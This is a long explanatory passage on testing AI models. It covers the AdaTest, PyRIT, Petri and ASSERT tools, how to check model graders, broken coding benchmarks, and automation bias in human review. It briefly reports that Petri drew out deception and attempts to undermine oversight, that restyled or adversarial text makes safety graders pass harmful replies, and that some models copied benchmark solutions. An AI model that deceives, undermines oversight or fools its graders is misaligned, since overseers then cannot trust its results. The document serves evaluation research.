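To compare AdaTest with CheckList, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early text generator used here to suggest the next word. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, one for each combination of model, topic and tool. Every task began with four tests that the model passed, and the participant tried to find as many failures on that topic as possible.

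People found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Someone found fewer with AdaTest in only one of the 80 cases, and the difference was a single test. The comparison was careful for one run by a tool's own makers. They removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting, randomised the order of the tools, and built CheckList a matching interface so that convenience would not decide the result.

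The study was narrow, though, because the researchers chose the topics and supplied the first tests. Participants never had to work out where to look, which is where CheckList's list of abilities had helped most. The models also date from 2022 or earlier. Better suggestions from current models might raise the fivefold figure, but current target models make fewer simple mistakes, which might lower it.

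The study of people with no technical background, which found a tenfold gain, supports the same conclusion. So does a smaller test in which one bilingual speaker looked for gender mistakes in English-to-Portuguese translation. With 20 minutes to divide between the two methods, the speaker found 4 bugs by hand and 32 with AdaTest. The handwritten attempts combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, nearly all about relatives and their jobs. The bugs found with AdaTest covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates, in sentences such as "The woman with the red dress is my best friend".

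Professional testers also miss bugs. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave AdaTest to a team building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList and had checked that changing a name didn't change the result, but nobody had thought to replace the name with "I". Within an hour of trying AdaTest, the team discovered that the model treated "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently.

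### AdaTest++ and plain requests

AdaTest's tester guides the language model with examples. To get tests about friendship, the tester has to write a few first and hope that the model picks up on the right similarity. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* introduced AdaTest++, which added a box for requests in plain language, such as "Write sentences about friendship". It also added a map of all the topics with the number of passes and failures in each, five request templates, and the "Not Sure" button.

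The researchers designed the ready-made requests after watching six specialists in the harms of algorithms, each with over seven years' experience, test a sentiment classifier. The specialists started with what they already knew, such as that models handle negation badly. When they found a failure, they guessed its cause and tested the guess. One saw the classifier rate "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected it would misread any sentence that starts happily and ends badly. With AdaTest++, a less experienced tester can turn such a guess into a request by writing half a sentence and asking the language model to complete it in many ways.

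Six practitioners from a large technology company then used the tool for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier for bias about people's identities, and three tested the GPT-3 question-answering bot. They found about 0.8 failures a minute. The researchers compare this with 0.2 to 0.5 in studies of CheckList and 0.6 to 2 in studies of AdaTest, where participants had an easier job because they started with a topic and some tests. Nobody in this study used plain AdaTest, so the results don't show how much the additions helped.

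The six participants covered 26 topics across the two tasks. Some topics came from the person and some from the model. One participant tested the bot on arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. Another, while looking for something else, saw the bot answer a question by repeating it, and opened a new folder for that failure. On average, participants themselves wrote about a fifth of their failing tests for the sentiment classifier and over a third for the bot. The language model wrote the rest, but often in response to a request that only a person would have made. One participant, for example, asked it for news about female priests and got two neutral sentences that the classifier rated negative.

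### PyRIT, Petri and ASSERT

The later tools test products that hold conversations and use other software, where a single test can run to dozens of messages. Nobody can judge 100 such tests in a few minutes, so the tools' developers have automated more of the checking, and the person makes most of their decisions before and after the search.

PyRIT consists of six parts that users can combine. As Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe them, they are:

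- collections of ready-made prompts
- converters that reword a prompt, translate it or turn it into sound or an image
- connections to the product under test
- scorers that grade the replies
- a memory that stores every exchange
- "orchestrators" that run the others as one attack

The person writes the objective in ordinary language, chooses the target and decides what the scorer should count as success. SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft as saying that PyRIT shows "hot spots" of possible risk for a professional to explore.

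*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what people still do in Microsoft's red teaming. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and the volume had made fully manual testing impractical. Team members start with the harm a product could do and work back to how it might happen. The same model might help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records, and a mistake in a summary of records matters far more. PyRIT has no component that chooses which harms to test for.

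Bullwinkel and colleagues find that model graders work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team calls in experts to judge replies in those fields. The team has also tested how chatbots answer people who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves, and is writing guidelines for such tests with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. All of this evidence comes from people at one company who helped to build PyRIT, and they give no figures for what the software found that people would have missed.

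In Petri, a person mainly contributes the seed instruction, which describes a scenario to try. A model then plays out the scenario with the target model. It can invent tools for the target and make up their results, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The researcher reads the worst transcripts and revises the scenario. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that, for the launch, the developers ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models and saw behaviour including deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and cooperation with misuse.

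Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* presents the current version as joint work with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. It comes with more than 170 seeds, and users can run all of them or a selection. This makes it easy to start, but a company that runs the supplied seeds unchanged lets Petri's makers decide what to look for, and they cannot know, for example, that the company's agent handles refunds.

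ASSERT is free software that turns a company's written description of how its agent should behave into scored tests. Microsoft (2026) announced it at its Build conference in June 2026. A developer might write that a travel-planning agent must not invent flight prices or agree to a trip that exceeds the customer's budget. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, a model first expands the description into definitions and difficult cases, then into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours. The software generates test conversations from the list, runs them, and records what the agent said and did. Another model then scores each run, citing the rule and the action behind the score.

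The developer writes the description and names the conditions to vary, such as the kind of user or the tools available. Developers and policy experts can also correct the model's list of behaviours before the tests are written. This is probably the most valuable step, since one correction changes every test that follows. But Microsoft describes it as something people can do, and a hurried team could accept the list unchanged.

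Microsoft compared ASSERT with a similar in-house program that started from the same descriptions, testing three target models for five behaviours, including flattery and unsafe health advice. Microsoft reported that ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour, turned up about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting, and revealed about twice as many distinct kinds of failure. It treats the last figure as only a rough indication because the kinds are hard to label consistently. The "intended behaviour" is whatever the description covers, so a danger missing from the description doesn't affect either program's coverage figure. Microsoft also warns that vague descriptions still produce vague test scenarios.

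### Manual, automated and mixed search

No data compare all three ways of searching for failures on the same product. ASSERT compares one automated method with another, and the Microsoft red team reports experience instead of counts. Among the tools described here, AdaTest (2022) still provides the best measurements of people working with and without a language model.

Manual search costs the most per test because a person writes each one. Red teamers can also see a great deal of disturbing material, Bullwinkel and colleagues note, and need to be able to stop and get support. Mixed search with AdaTest reduces the writing but still needs a person in every round. Automated search can run overnight, but someone still has to read the results. Microsoft says ASSERT's most useful output is often the collection of failures and records, more than the summary score. That collection takes time to go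 through, so a team that budgets only for computing will leave transcripts unread.

Models are good at producing many versions of an idea, as the Portuguese translations showed. Software can also repeat the same test many times. In one operation, the Microsoft team devised a test of an image generator, using prompts that described people at work without mentioning gender. Software sent each prompt 50 times, and the team labelled the results by hand. One picture of a male boss and a female secretary proves little, but 50 pictures can show a tendency.

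The methods also miss different things. A person working alone misses whatever they do not think of, as the task-spotting team did with "I". A program that only sends messages to a model misses faults elsewhere in the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe such a fault in a video-processing application, where an outdated component could have given an attacker access to internal systems. They add that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of a system, and that people wrote the messages by hand for one such attack on private data.

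Attack software can also distract testers from ordinary users. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that most research on AI safety assumes a user who wants to break the system, although a harmful reply is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it. To find those failures, a tester has to set aside the attacks and ask the kinds of questions a tired or worried customer would ask.

Mixed search seems the best choice for a new product, when the team is still learning what can go wrong and a person surprised by an odd answer can start a new line of search. Automated search makes more sense once the team has written down its rules and wants to retest the product against them after every change. With either method, people still need to examine the whole system by hand.

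### How the search goes wrong

A search that starts from examples tends to stay near them, so AdaTest includes several measures to vary its suggestions. It gives lower priority to tests that resemble ones already chosen for the prompt, and randomly skips strong candidates a quarter of the time. It requests one new item at a time because items in longer lists drift towards a single subject. These measures vary the tests within a topic but do less to suggest new topics. The tool can propose topics too, but Ribeiro and Lundberg expect fewer good suggestions at that level than within a narrow topic.

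The expectation also narrows the search. In the "Sensitive" topic, every test requires that the classifier not rate a sentence as negative, so the program looks for sentences that the classifier rates too negatively. If the classifier also rates some insults as positive, the program ranks those insults at the bottom of the list, where nobody looks. To find them, somebody has to think of adding a second topic with the opposite expectation.

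Testers can make the problem worse by looking only for failures. In the AdaTest++ study, one participant suspected bias against Mormons and asked for sentences that showed it. The researchers point out that the participant should also have tried unbiased sentences about Mormons, to find out whether merely mentioning the group affected the result. Two others collected the bot's arithmetic mistakes but did not save the sums it got right, although saving them takes almost no effort. Without those sums, they could not tell whether the bot was unable to add or only made occasional mistakes.

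The language model that writes the tests has gaps of its own. Ribeiro and Lundberg say that theirs could not be steered to write very long texts or to use languages missing from its training. The AdaTest++ researchers add that such models do not reflect the diversity of the real world, so their suggestions probably don't either. In their study of the question-answering bot, GPT-3 both wrote the test questions and answered them. They saw this as using the model's abilities to find its own failures, and it did find some. But GPT-3 was unlikely to write questions about subjects not covered in its training, so the bot's ignorance of them would have gone unnoticed. Using a different model to write the tests should help, though models trained on similar text may share the same gaps.

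The target may also detect that one of Petri's invented situations is a test. IT Brief New Zealand points out that the result may then be a weaker guide to how the target would act elsewhere.

Most of these studies measure failures per minute, which shows how fast a search goes but not how much is left to find. Suppose one tester finds 40 failures in ten minutes, all of them neutral sentences about immigration that the classifier rates as negative. Another finds six in the same time, each with a different cause. The first tester's rate is nearly seven times higher, but they may have found only one bug, while the second found six. Removing near-duplicates, as Ribeiro and Lundberg did, only partly corrects this distortion, because sentences as different as "I am an undocumented new hire" and "I am for refugee immigration" could easily share a cause.

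A team can learn more about coverage by having two people search separately and comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the first tester finds *a* bugs, the second finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the total is roughly

total ≈ *a* × *b* / *c*.

If two testers each find ten bugs and five are the same, there are probably about 20 bugs in total, and the team has seen 15 of them. If only one is the same, the estimate rises to 100, and the team has seen 19. These estimates assume that every bug is equally easy to find. In practice some are easier than others, and both testers tend to find those, so the true total is usually higher.

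Participants in the AdaTest++ study created 27 topics by the researchers' detailed count, and only two overlapped. The numbers are too small for an estimate, and the three people who tested the sentiment classifier had 13 subjects to choose from at the start, so they may have just chosen different ones. But when people produce such different lists after searching for half an hour, a fourth tester would very likely find something new.

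## Grading the outputs and checking the graders

An automated search can produce ten thousand replies overnight, and a grader must then identify the failures. If the grader is often wrong, the team will waste time reviewing replies that were fine, and may release a product with faults it believes it has ruled out. The team therefore has to test the grader before relying on the results.

### Rules, people and models

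A rule suits anything that software can check exactly, such as whether an agent refunded more than its limit. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. Rules work badly when outputs can take many forms. If a scanner counts an attack as defeated whenever the reply contains "I can't help with that", a chatbot that writes those words and then gives the instructions anyway will pass. Still, rules can draw on a good deal of expertise. CyberSecEval, one of the four programs that *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* compared in 2024, looks for insecure code using rules that Meta's security experts wrote.

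Human grading suits outputs that take expertise to judge, and new products whose specification is still changing as people read the outputs. For example, a pharmacist can see that a reply about two medicines leaves out the one interaction that matters. But grading by pharmacists is slow and expensive, and two pharmacists will sometimes disagree.

A model grader interprets the text, as a person does, and can grade all ten thousand replies overnight. It suits clearly written criteria that a careful reader could apply from the reply alone, such as whether the chatbot told the user to see a doctor. For the medicines chatbot, a team might use a rule to check the maximum dose, a model to check for the advice to see a doctor, and a pharmacist to review a sample of all the replies.

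Model graders need the most checking because their mistakes are hard to predict. A faulty rule, by contrast, fails the same way each time, so a programmer can read the code and see why. According to the 2024 comparison, PyRIT has a method for evaluating its own model grader. Users of other tools may have to set up this check themselves.

### Measuring a grader's errors

Two numbers describe how good a grader is. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. A team can measure both as follows:

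1. Draw a random sample of outputs from the product, including outputs that the grader passed.
2. Have people label each one against the specification without seeing the grader's verdict.
3. Compare the two sets of verdicts and work out sensitivity and specificity.
4. Use these figures to correct the failure rate that the grader reports.
5. Repeat the exercise after any change to the grader's model, its prompt, the specification or the product.

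The first step matters because a team that reads only the flagged outputs learns how many flags are false, but not how many failures the grader missed. The second step keeps people from simply agreeing with the grader.

Suppose the medicines chatbot gives 10,000 replies and 2% of them, or 200, are failures. The grader has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 160 of the failures. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the 9,800 acceptable replies, or 490. The 650 flags give a measured failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and only about a quarter of them are correct. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags, because it applies to so many acceptable replies.

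In general,

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.015 / 0.75, which is 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to model graders.

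Uncorrected rates also understate progress. If the team halves the true failure rate from 2% to 1%, the grader will flag 80 real failures and 495 acceptable replies. The reported rate falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the fix had barely worked.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the human labels behind it. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If specificity is measured on 500 acceptable replies, the corrected failure rate in this example is 2%, give or take about 2.5 points, so the team could not rule out that the chatbot almost never fails. Narrowing that margin to half a point would take more than 12,000 labelled replies. If people instead labelled 500 replies drawn at random and ignored the grader, they would know the failure rate to within about 1.2 points. The team may therefore do better to have people read a random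 sample when measuring a rare failure.

Lee and colleagues found something similar with real graders. They tested seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on which of two chatbots answered better. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on a direct count of the same human labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. But the grader is also useful for finding failures that a small sample would miss. It turned up 160 real failures, while a random sample of 500 would contain about ten.

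Ten failures are also too few to measure the grader's sensitivity. If the grader catches eight of the ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 94%. The team can add failures it already knows about from earlier testing. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test, provided the grader is as likely to catch a failure in one as in the other. This condition may not be met, because the failures a team already knows about may be easier to catch than the rest.

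### When the product changes under the grader

A fix can change the style of good replies as well as remove bad ones. Suppose the retrained chatbot fails half as often but writes in a chattier style, and the grader now wrongly flags 6% of acceptable replies instead of 5%. The reported failure rate would rise from 6.5% to 6.7%, and the team would conclude that its fix had made things worse. Correcting the new rate with the grader's old specificity gives 2.3%, which still wrongly suggests that failures have increased.

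A grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this for two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. The paper summarises a grader's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. When Mistral Large graded the mathematics answers, its J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. On biology, its J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using one set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher on biology, with high confidence.

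Dividing by J magnifies any error in the other figures. In the chatbot example J is 0.75, so an error of one point in the specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.3 points. If J were 0.3, the same error would move the rate by more than three points. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model in a comparison and treating all estimates with caution when J is low. The versions before and after a fix count as separate models, so a debugging team needs fresh human labels for the new version.

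### How reliable model graders are

A safety grader with good published accuracy figures can still raise mostly false alarms in use. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-source graders on 100 replies, half of them judged unsafe by at least two of three human annotators. WildGuard missed 2% of the unsafe replies, LLaMA Guard 4%, HarmBench's grader 12% and ShieldGemma 50%. With only 50 unsafe replies, the gap between WildGuard and LLaMA Guard is a single reply, which is weak evidence that WildGuard is better. Both wrongly flagged 12% of the safe replies. At that rate, only about one flag in seven on the medicines chatbot would be real.

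The researchers then had a model rewrite the same replies in other styles. Human annotators, who did not see the original labels, gave almost exactly the same verdicts on the new versions. But when the replies read like stories, HarmBench's grader missed 36% of the unsafe ones, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. Bullet points slightly improved all four graders. The stories were not written to deceive a grader, but Eiras and colleagues also found that adding text designed to do so could make some graders pass every harmful reply.

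Apologies have a similar effect. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that models acting as safety graders respond to such surface features. Larger models were not always more robust, and graders that agreed more often with people were not necessarily harder to mislead. A team should therefore check how often a grader agrees with people within different styles and lengths of reply, as well as overall.

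A grader's ratings also depend on its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of a grading prompt, all with the same definition of harm, on one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The grader read the replies of six models to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful. Most of that range came from wording alone. For example, the set of prompts that called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently gave higher rates than the set that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

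The grading prompt affected some models and categories more than others. GPT-4.1's harm rate moved by only two points, and the same models ranked safest and least safe under every prompt. Averaged over the six models, the rate for requests involving copyrighted text moved by almost 40 points, while no other category moved by more than about five. This is probably because people could disagree about whether paraphrasing a copyrighted text does any harm, and the definition didn't settle the question. The study shows that a harm rate means little unless the exact grading prompt is reported with it, but Zhang had no human labels to determine which prompt was right.

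Subject matter makes an even larger difference. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade GPT-4o-mini's replies to requests. Some requests were openly dangerous, such as those about violence. Others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The graders answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe.

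On violent and similar requests in English, the graders agreed about safety 92% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. On the regulated matters they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, which is no better than chance. Agreement could be high while alpha was low because most graders called nearly everything safe. Two people who each say "safe" nine times out of ten without reading anything will still agree 82% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that alpha can seem too low when one answer dominates. But the disagreement was real, since Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice at all. A better grader would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the specification.

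A grader can also give consistent verdicts that are useless. GPT-4o-mini, grading replies it had written itself about regulated matters, gave every reply the same safety verdict in English and in five translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed one English reply but failed its Hindi translation for lacking a warning that the English version lacked too. The researchers noticed that Gemini was better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing what was missing. This is a serious weakness when grading a chatbot about medicines, where the worst replies may be the ones that omit a warning. One remedy is to have the grader look for each required warning by name.

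### Attacks, and why a panel may not help

Red teaming makes grading harder because attacks often produce strange text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four open-source safety graders with human labels on 6,642 replies from four models under attack. The graders were right only slightly more often than chance, and adjusting the threshold for flagging a reply did not help much.

The four graders did badly, but on an unusual sample. The researchers had people label only replies that a different grader had already flagged, because nearly all the others were plain refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. The sample therefore contained the cases most likely to confuse the four graders, and they would certainly do better across all replies to all attacks. The result matters most for scanner reports, which also consist of flagged replies.

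Repeated attempts add to the problem, because some attacks try thousands of variations of a request and count as successful if the grader flags a single reply. If a grader wrongly flags just 1% of harmless replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100, and the scanner will then report a successful attack on a model that did nothing wrong. The researchers found that an attack of this type, Best-of-N, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison but the lowest once they allowed for false flags. They suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. A team can also have someone read the flagged replies.

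Graders can share blind spots, just as a test-writing model and its target can, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first was right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes requests on which the four graders were nearly unanimous and wrong, and averaging their scores did not produce clear agreement with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got better results by choosing panel members for their resistance to surface features, though this solved only part of the problem.

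Nearly all the graders in these studies are smaller or older than the best models of autumn 2026. Newer graders probably make fewer mistakes, but a team has to label a sample to know how many fewer they make on its own product. The studies suggest labelling advice that depends on professional rules, replies that leave something out, replies in unusual styles or languages, and anything a scanner reports as a successful attack.

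### When the tests are wrong

Rule-based graders also go wrong, though they seem safer because anyone can inspect the rules. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that AI companies used for years to measure their models. In each task, a model receives a real problem report from an open-source project and has to repair the code. Automatic tests then grade the repair. Some come from the project's own repair and fail until the code is fixed. The others check that the new code has not broken anything that already worked. The model can't see the tests and has to pass all of them.

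The original SWE-bench tasks had known faults, so in August 2024 OpenAI released a better selection, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called "human-validated". OpenAI had software experts review 1,699 tasks, three independently judging each, and kept 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one set of tests would run only if the solution contained a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions didn't mention. In another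 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. Across the whole set of 500 tasks, at least 82 (16%) are faulty. Choosing tasks this way works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but it is likely to miss tests that accept bad work, because a model would usually pass those.

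OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI ran an automatic filter over all 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, which flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all 731. In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

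The engineers named tests that let incomplete work through as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Such tests may be common. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 70% are sound, so models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set. A model can pass a broken task when the tests are too easy or when it has seen the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

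The later reviewers could study dozens of failed attempts by a capable model, which the experts of 2024 didn't have, so the problems those experts missed don't show that they were careless. Checking whether a rejected solution is actually wrong is much easier than imagining every correct solution a test might reject. Any team can use this method by reading the test when a good model keeps failing it, before trying to fix the model, and by also reading a few of the passes.

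### People who check machines

So far, people have supplied the standard for measuring a machine, but often they instead review a machine's verdict and approve or overrule it. This is harder than it looks because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists categorised 50 breast scans, each shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct and for 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

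Explanations do not reliably protect people from mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools and then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Those tools were for older kinds of model, but model graders now give reasons in fluent English, which are even more persuasive. These reasons can be useful to someone who checks them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found cases in which a grader mentioned a safety problem in a comment but still marked the reply as safe, so a reviewer who read only the verdict would miss the problem.

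Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that a person and an AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The difference was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The pairs did better than people working without AI, but they tended to fall short of the better partner on tasks that involved making a decision, as grading does. Working together improved results when the person alone was better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone was better. People apparently overrule the AI too often when it is good and too rarely when it is bad.

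This suggests giving people the grading tasks they do better than a model. A pharmacist may well improve on the model when judging whether a reply describes a drug interaction correctly, but probably won't when checking 3,000 replies for a disclaimer, which is also tiring work.

Several measures help, and the simplest is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's engineers judged each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of slowing people down in an experiment with 199 participants, including asking for the person's own answer first and showing the AI's suggestion only on request. People still followed some wrong suggestions, but less often than when the AI simply explained itself. Participants gave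 the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its reviewing software based on reviewers' preferences may choose the wrong one.

Even when reviewers make a blind first judgement, knowing why a case was selected can influence them. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and "not broken" was not the most common answer for any of them. The filter may have been excellent, but people may also look harder for a fault when they know that every case is suspect. Including some of the 445 unflagged tasks would have helped to separate these explanations and would have shown what the filter missed.

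The people who supply the labels also need checking. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before starting, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95%. These checks are a reasonable minimum. Short sessions and a varied queue should help with fatigue. A grader that raises fewer false flags should also help, because people who find that three in four flags are false will soon expect the next one to be false.

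### Whether a weak reviewer is worth having

A sceptic may say that if reviewers mostly agree with the machine, a human reviewer adds no control and may do harm by making everyone else less careful. Green (2022) made a similar argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that such policies expect. The policies then make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people assigned to oversee them.

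The arithmetic supports him about bad reviewers. Of the medicines chatbot's 650 flags, 160 mark real failures. A reviewer who approves every flag changes nothing. An exhausted reviewer who decides at random will keep about 325 flags, of which only a quarter are real, and discard about 80 real failures. The product is then worse off than with no reviewer, even though its records show that a human checked every flag.

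A good reviewer makes the same list much more useful. If the reviewer upholds 90% of the real flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones, 193 flags will remain, three-quarters of them real. The reviewer never sees the 40 failures that the grader passed, so someone must also read a sample of the passes.

The objection is right about many reviewers, but it doesn't show that all review is useless. A team has to measure which kind of reviewer it has. It can do this the same way it tests a model grader, by slipping 50 known failures and 50 known good replies into the queue unmarked and counting the reviewer's mistakes. The review is useful if the reviewer catches 45 of the failures and passes 45 of the good replies, but not if the reviewer simply repeats the verdict the machine attached to each reply.

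Green makes a similar proposal. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work, before the public reviews the case. A company can adopt the second requirement without waiting for a law. It also has to give the reviewer enough time, the whole conversation instead of the machine's summary, and the authority to overrule the grader's verdict without defending each decision to someone with a deadline. If the reviewer still does no better than the grader alone, the company should assign a different task, such as labelling a smaller sample blind, and stop describing the original arrangement as human review.

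## Fixing a failure and testing again

Once a grader has confirmed a failure, the team has to fix it, and the fix can cause new failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg designed AdaTest to account for this. Its testing loop is part of a larger debugging loop, in which the team finds failures, repairs the model, and then tests it again.

### How a repair overshoots

The immigration tests show why the second search matters. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that RoBERTa-Large, trained to classify sentiment, rated neutral sentences such as "I am an undocumented new hire" as negative. They fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on a small set of new examples, the failed tests labelled with the correct answers. They mixed in some of the original training data so that the model would not get worse at classifying sentiment in general.

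The repaired model passed the tests. But when the researchers ran the testing loop again, they found that it now rated almost every statement about immigration as neutral, including "I am against all deportations" and "I oppose the Muslim ban", which they wanted it to rate as negative. They fine-tuned it again on the old and new tests together, and it then distinguished neutral statements from negative ones.

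Every example in the first repair was about immigration, and none of them was negative. A model can fit such examples by learning the difference between describing someone's status and opposing a policy, or by learning a simpler rule that anything about immigration is neutral. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. To expose it, someone has to test a sentence on the same subject with a different right answer, and the right answer depends on the product. Microsoft points out that "I oppose the Muslim ban" should not be labeled neutral if the product has to detect whether people are for or against something.

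A repair can also be too narrow. Ribeiro and Lundberg warn that a model may improve on the topics in the tests and still fail on a related sentence such as "I have a work visa".

### Why the old tests no longer count

After the repair, the immigration tests can't show whether the model has improved, because it has already been given each sentence with its answer and may pass only because it has memorized them.

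The usual precaution is to train on some tests and keep the rest for checking. This guards against memorising, but it would not have caught the immigration shortcut, because "neutral" was an acceptable answer for every test in the folder and the model would have passed the reserved tests too. A team therefore needs new tests, written after the repair and aimed at what the repair might have broken. These are quick to produce with AdaTest, but CheckList's tests take much longer to write, so a team that trains on them uses up tests that are slow to replace.

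### What several rounds achieved

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared repairs on two RoBERTa-Large models. One decided whether two questions were duplicates, and the other classified sentiment. They sorted the published CheckList tests into topics and counted a topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. Before any repairs, the models failed 22 of 53 duplicate-question topics and 11 of 39 sentiment topics.

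For each task, they picked six topics with high failure rates and repaired them in two ways. The first used 50 CheckList examples per topic. The second started with five examples and ran the debugging loop until new failures became hard to find. The loop took an average of 2.83 rounds and produced about 42 tests per topic for duplicate questions, and took 3.83 rounds and produced about 56 tests per topic for sentiment.

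The AdaTest repairs almost always fixed the topics they targeted and several others, without breaking any that had passed. The CheckList repairs often broke other topics, even with up to 500 examples. The researchers also tried Polyjuice, a program that writes altered versions of existing examples. On duplicate questions, Polyjuice fixed two topics and broke one with thousands of labelled examples, while AdaTest fixed 11 and broke none with about 250.

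AdaTest's sentences were more varied than CheckList's templates, which may explain part of the difference. But models trained only on the first round of AdaTest sentences also tended to break topics, so the later rounds seem to have mattered. For example, training on one topic taught the model that "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" are duplicates. Further testing showed that the model had then begun to match questions about becoming more of something with questions about becoming more of its opposite, and even "more British" with "less American".

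The researchers also measured accuracy on each task's ordinary validation data and on a harder outside dataset. These are the percentages of correct answers after training on all six topics:

| Test data | Before repair | CheckList repair | AdaTest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
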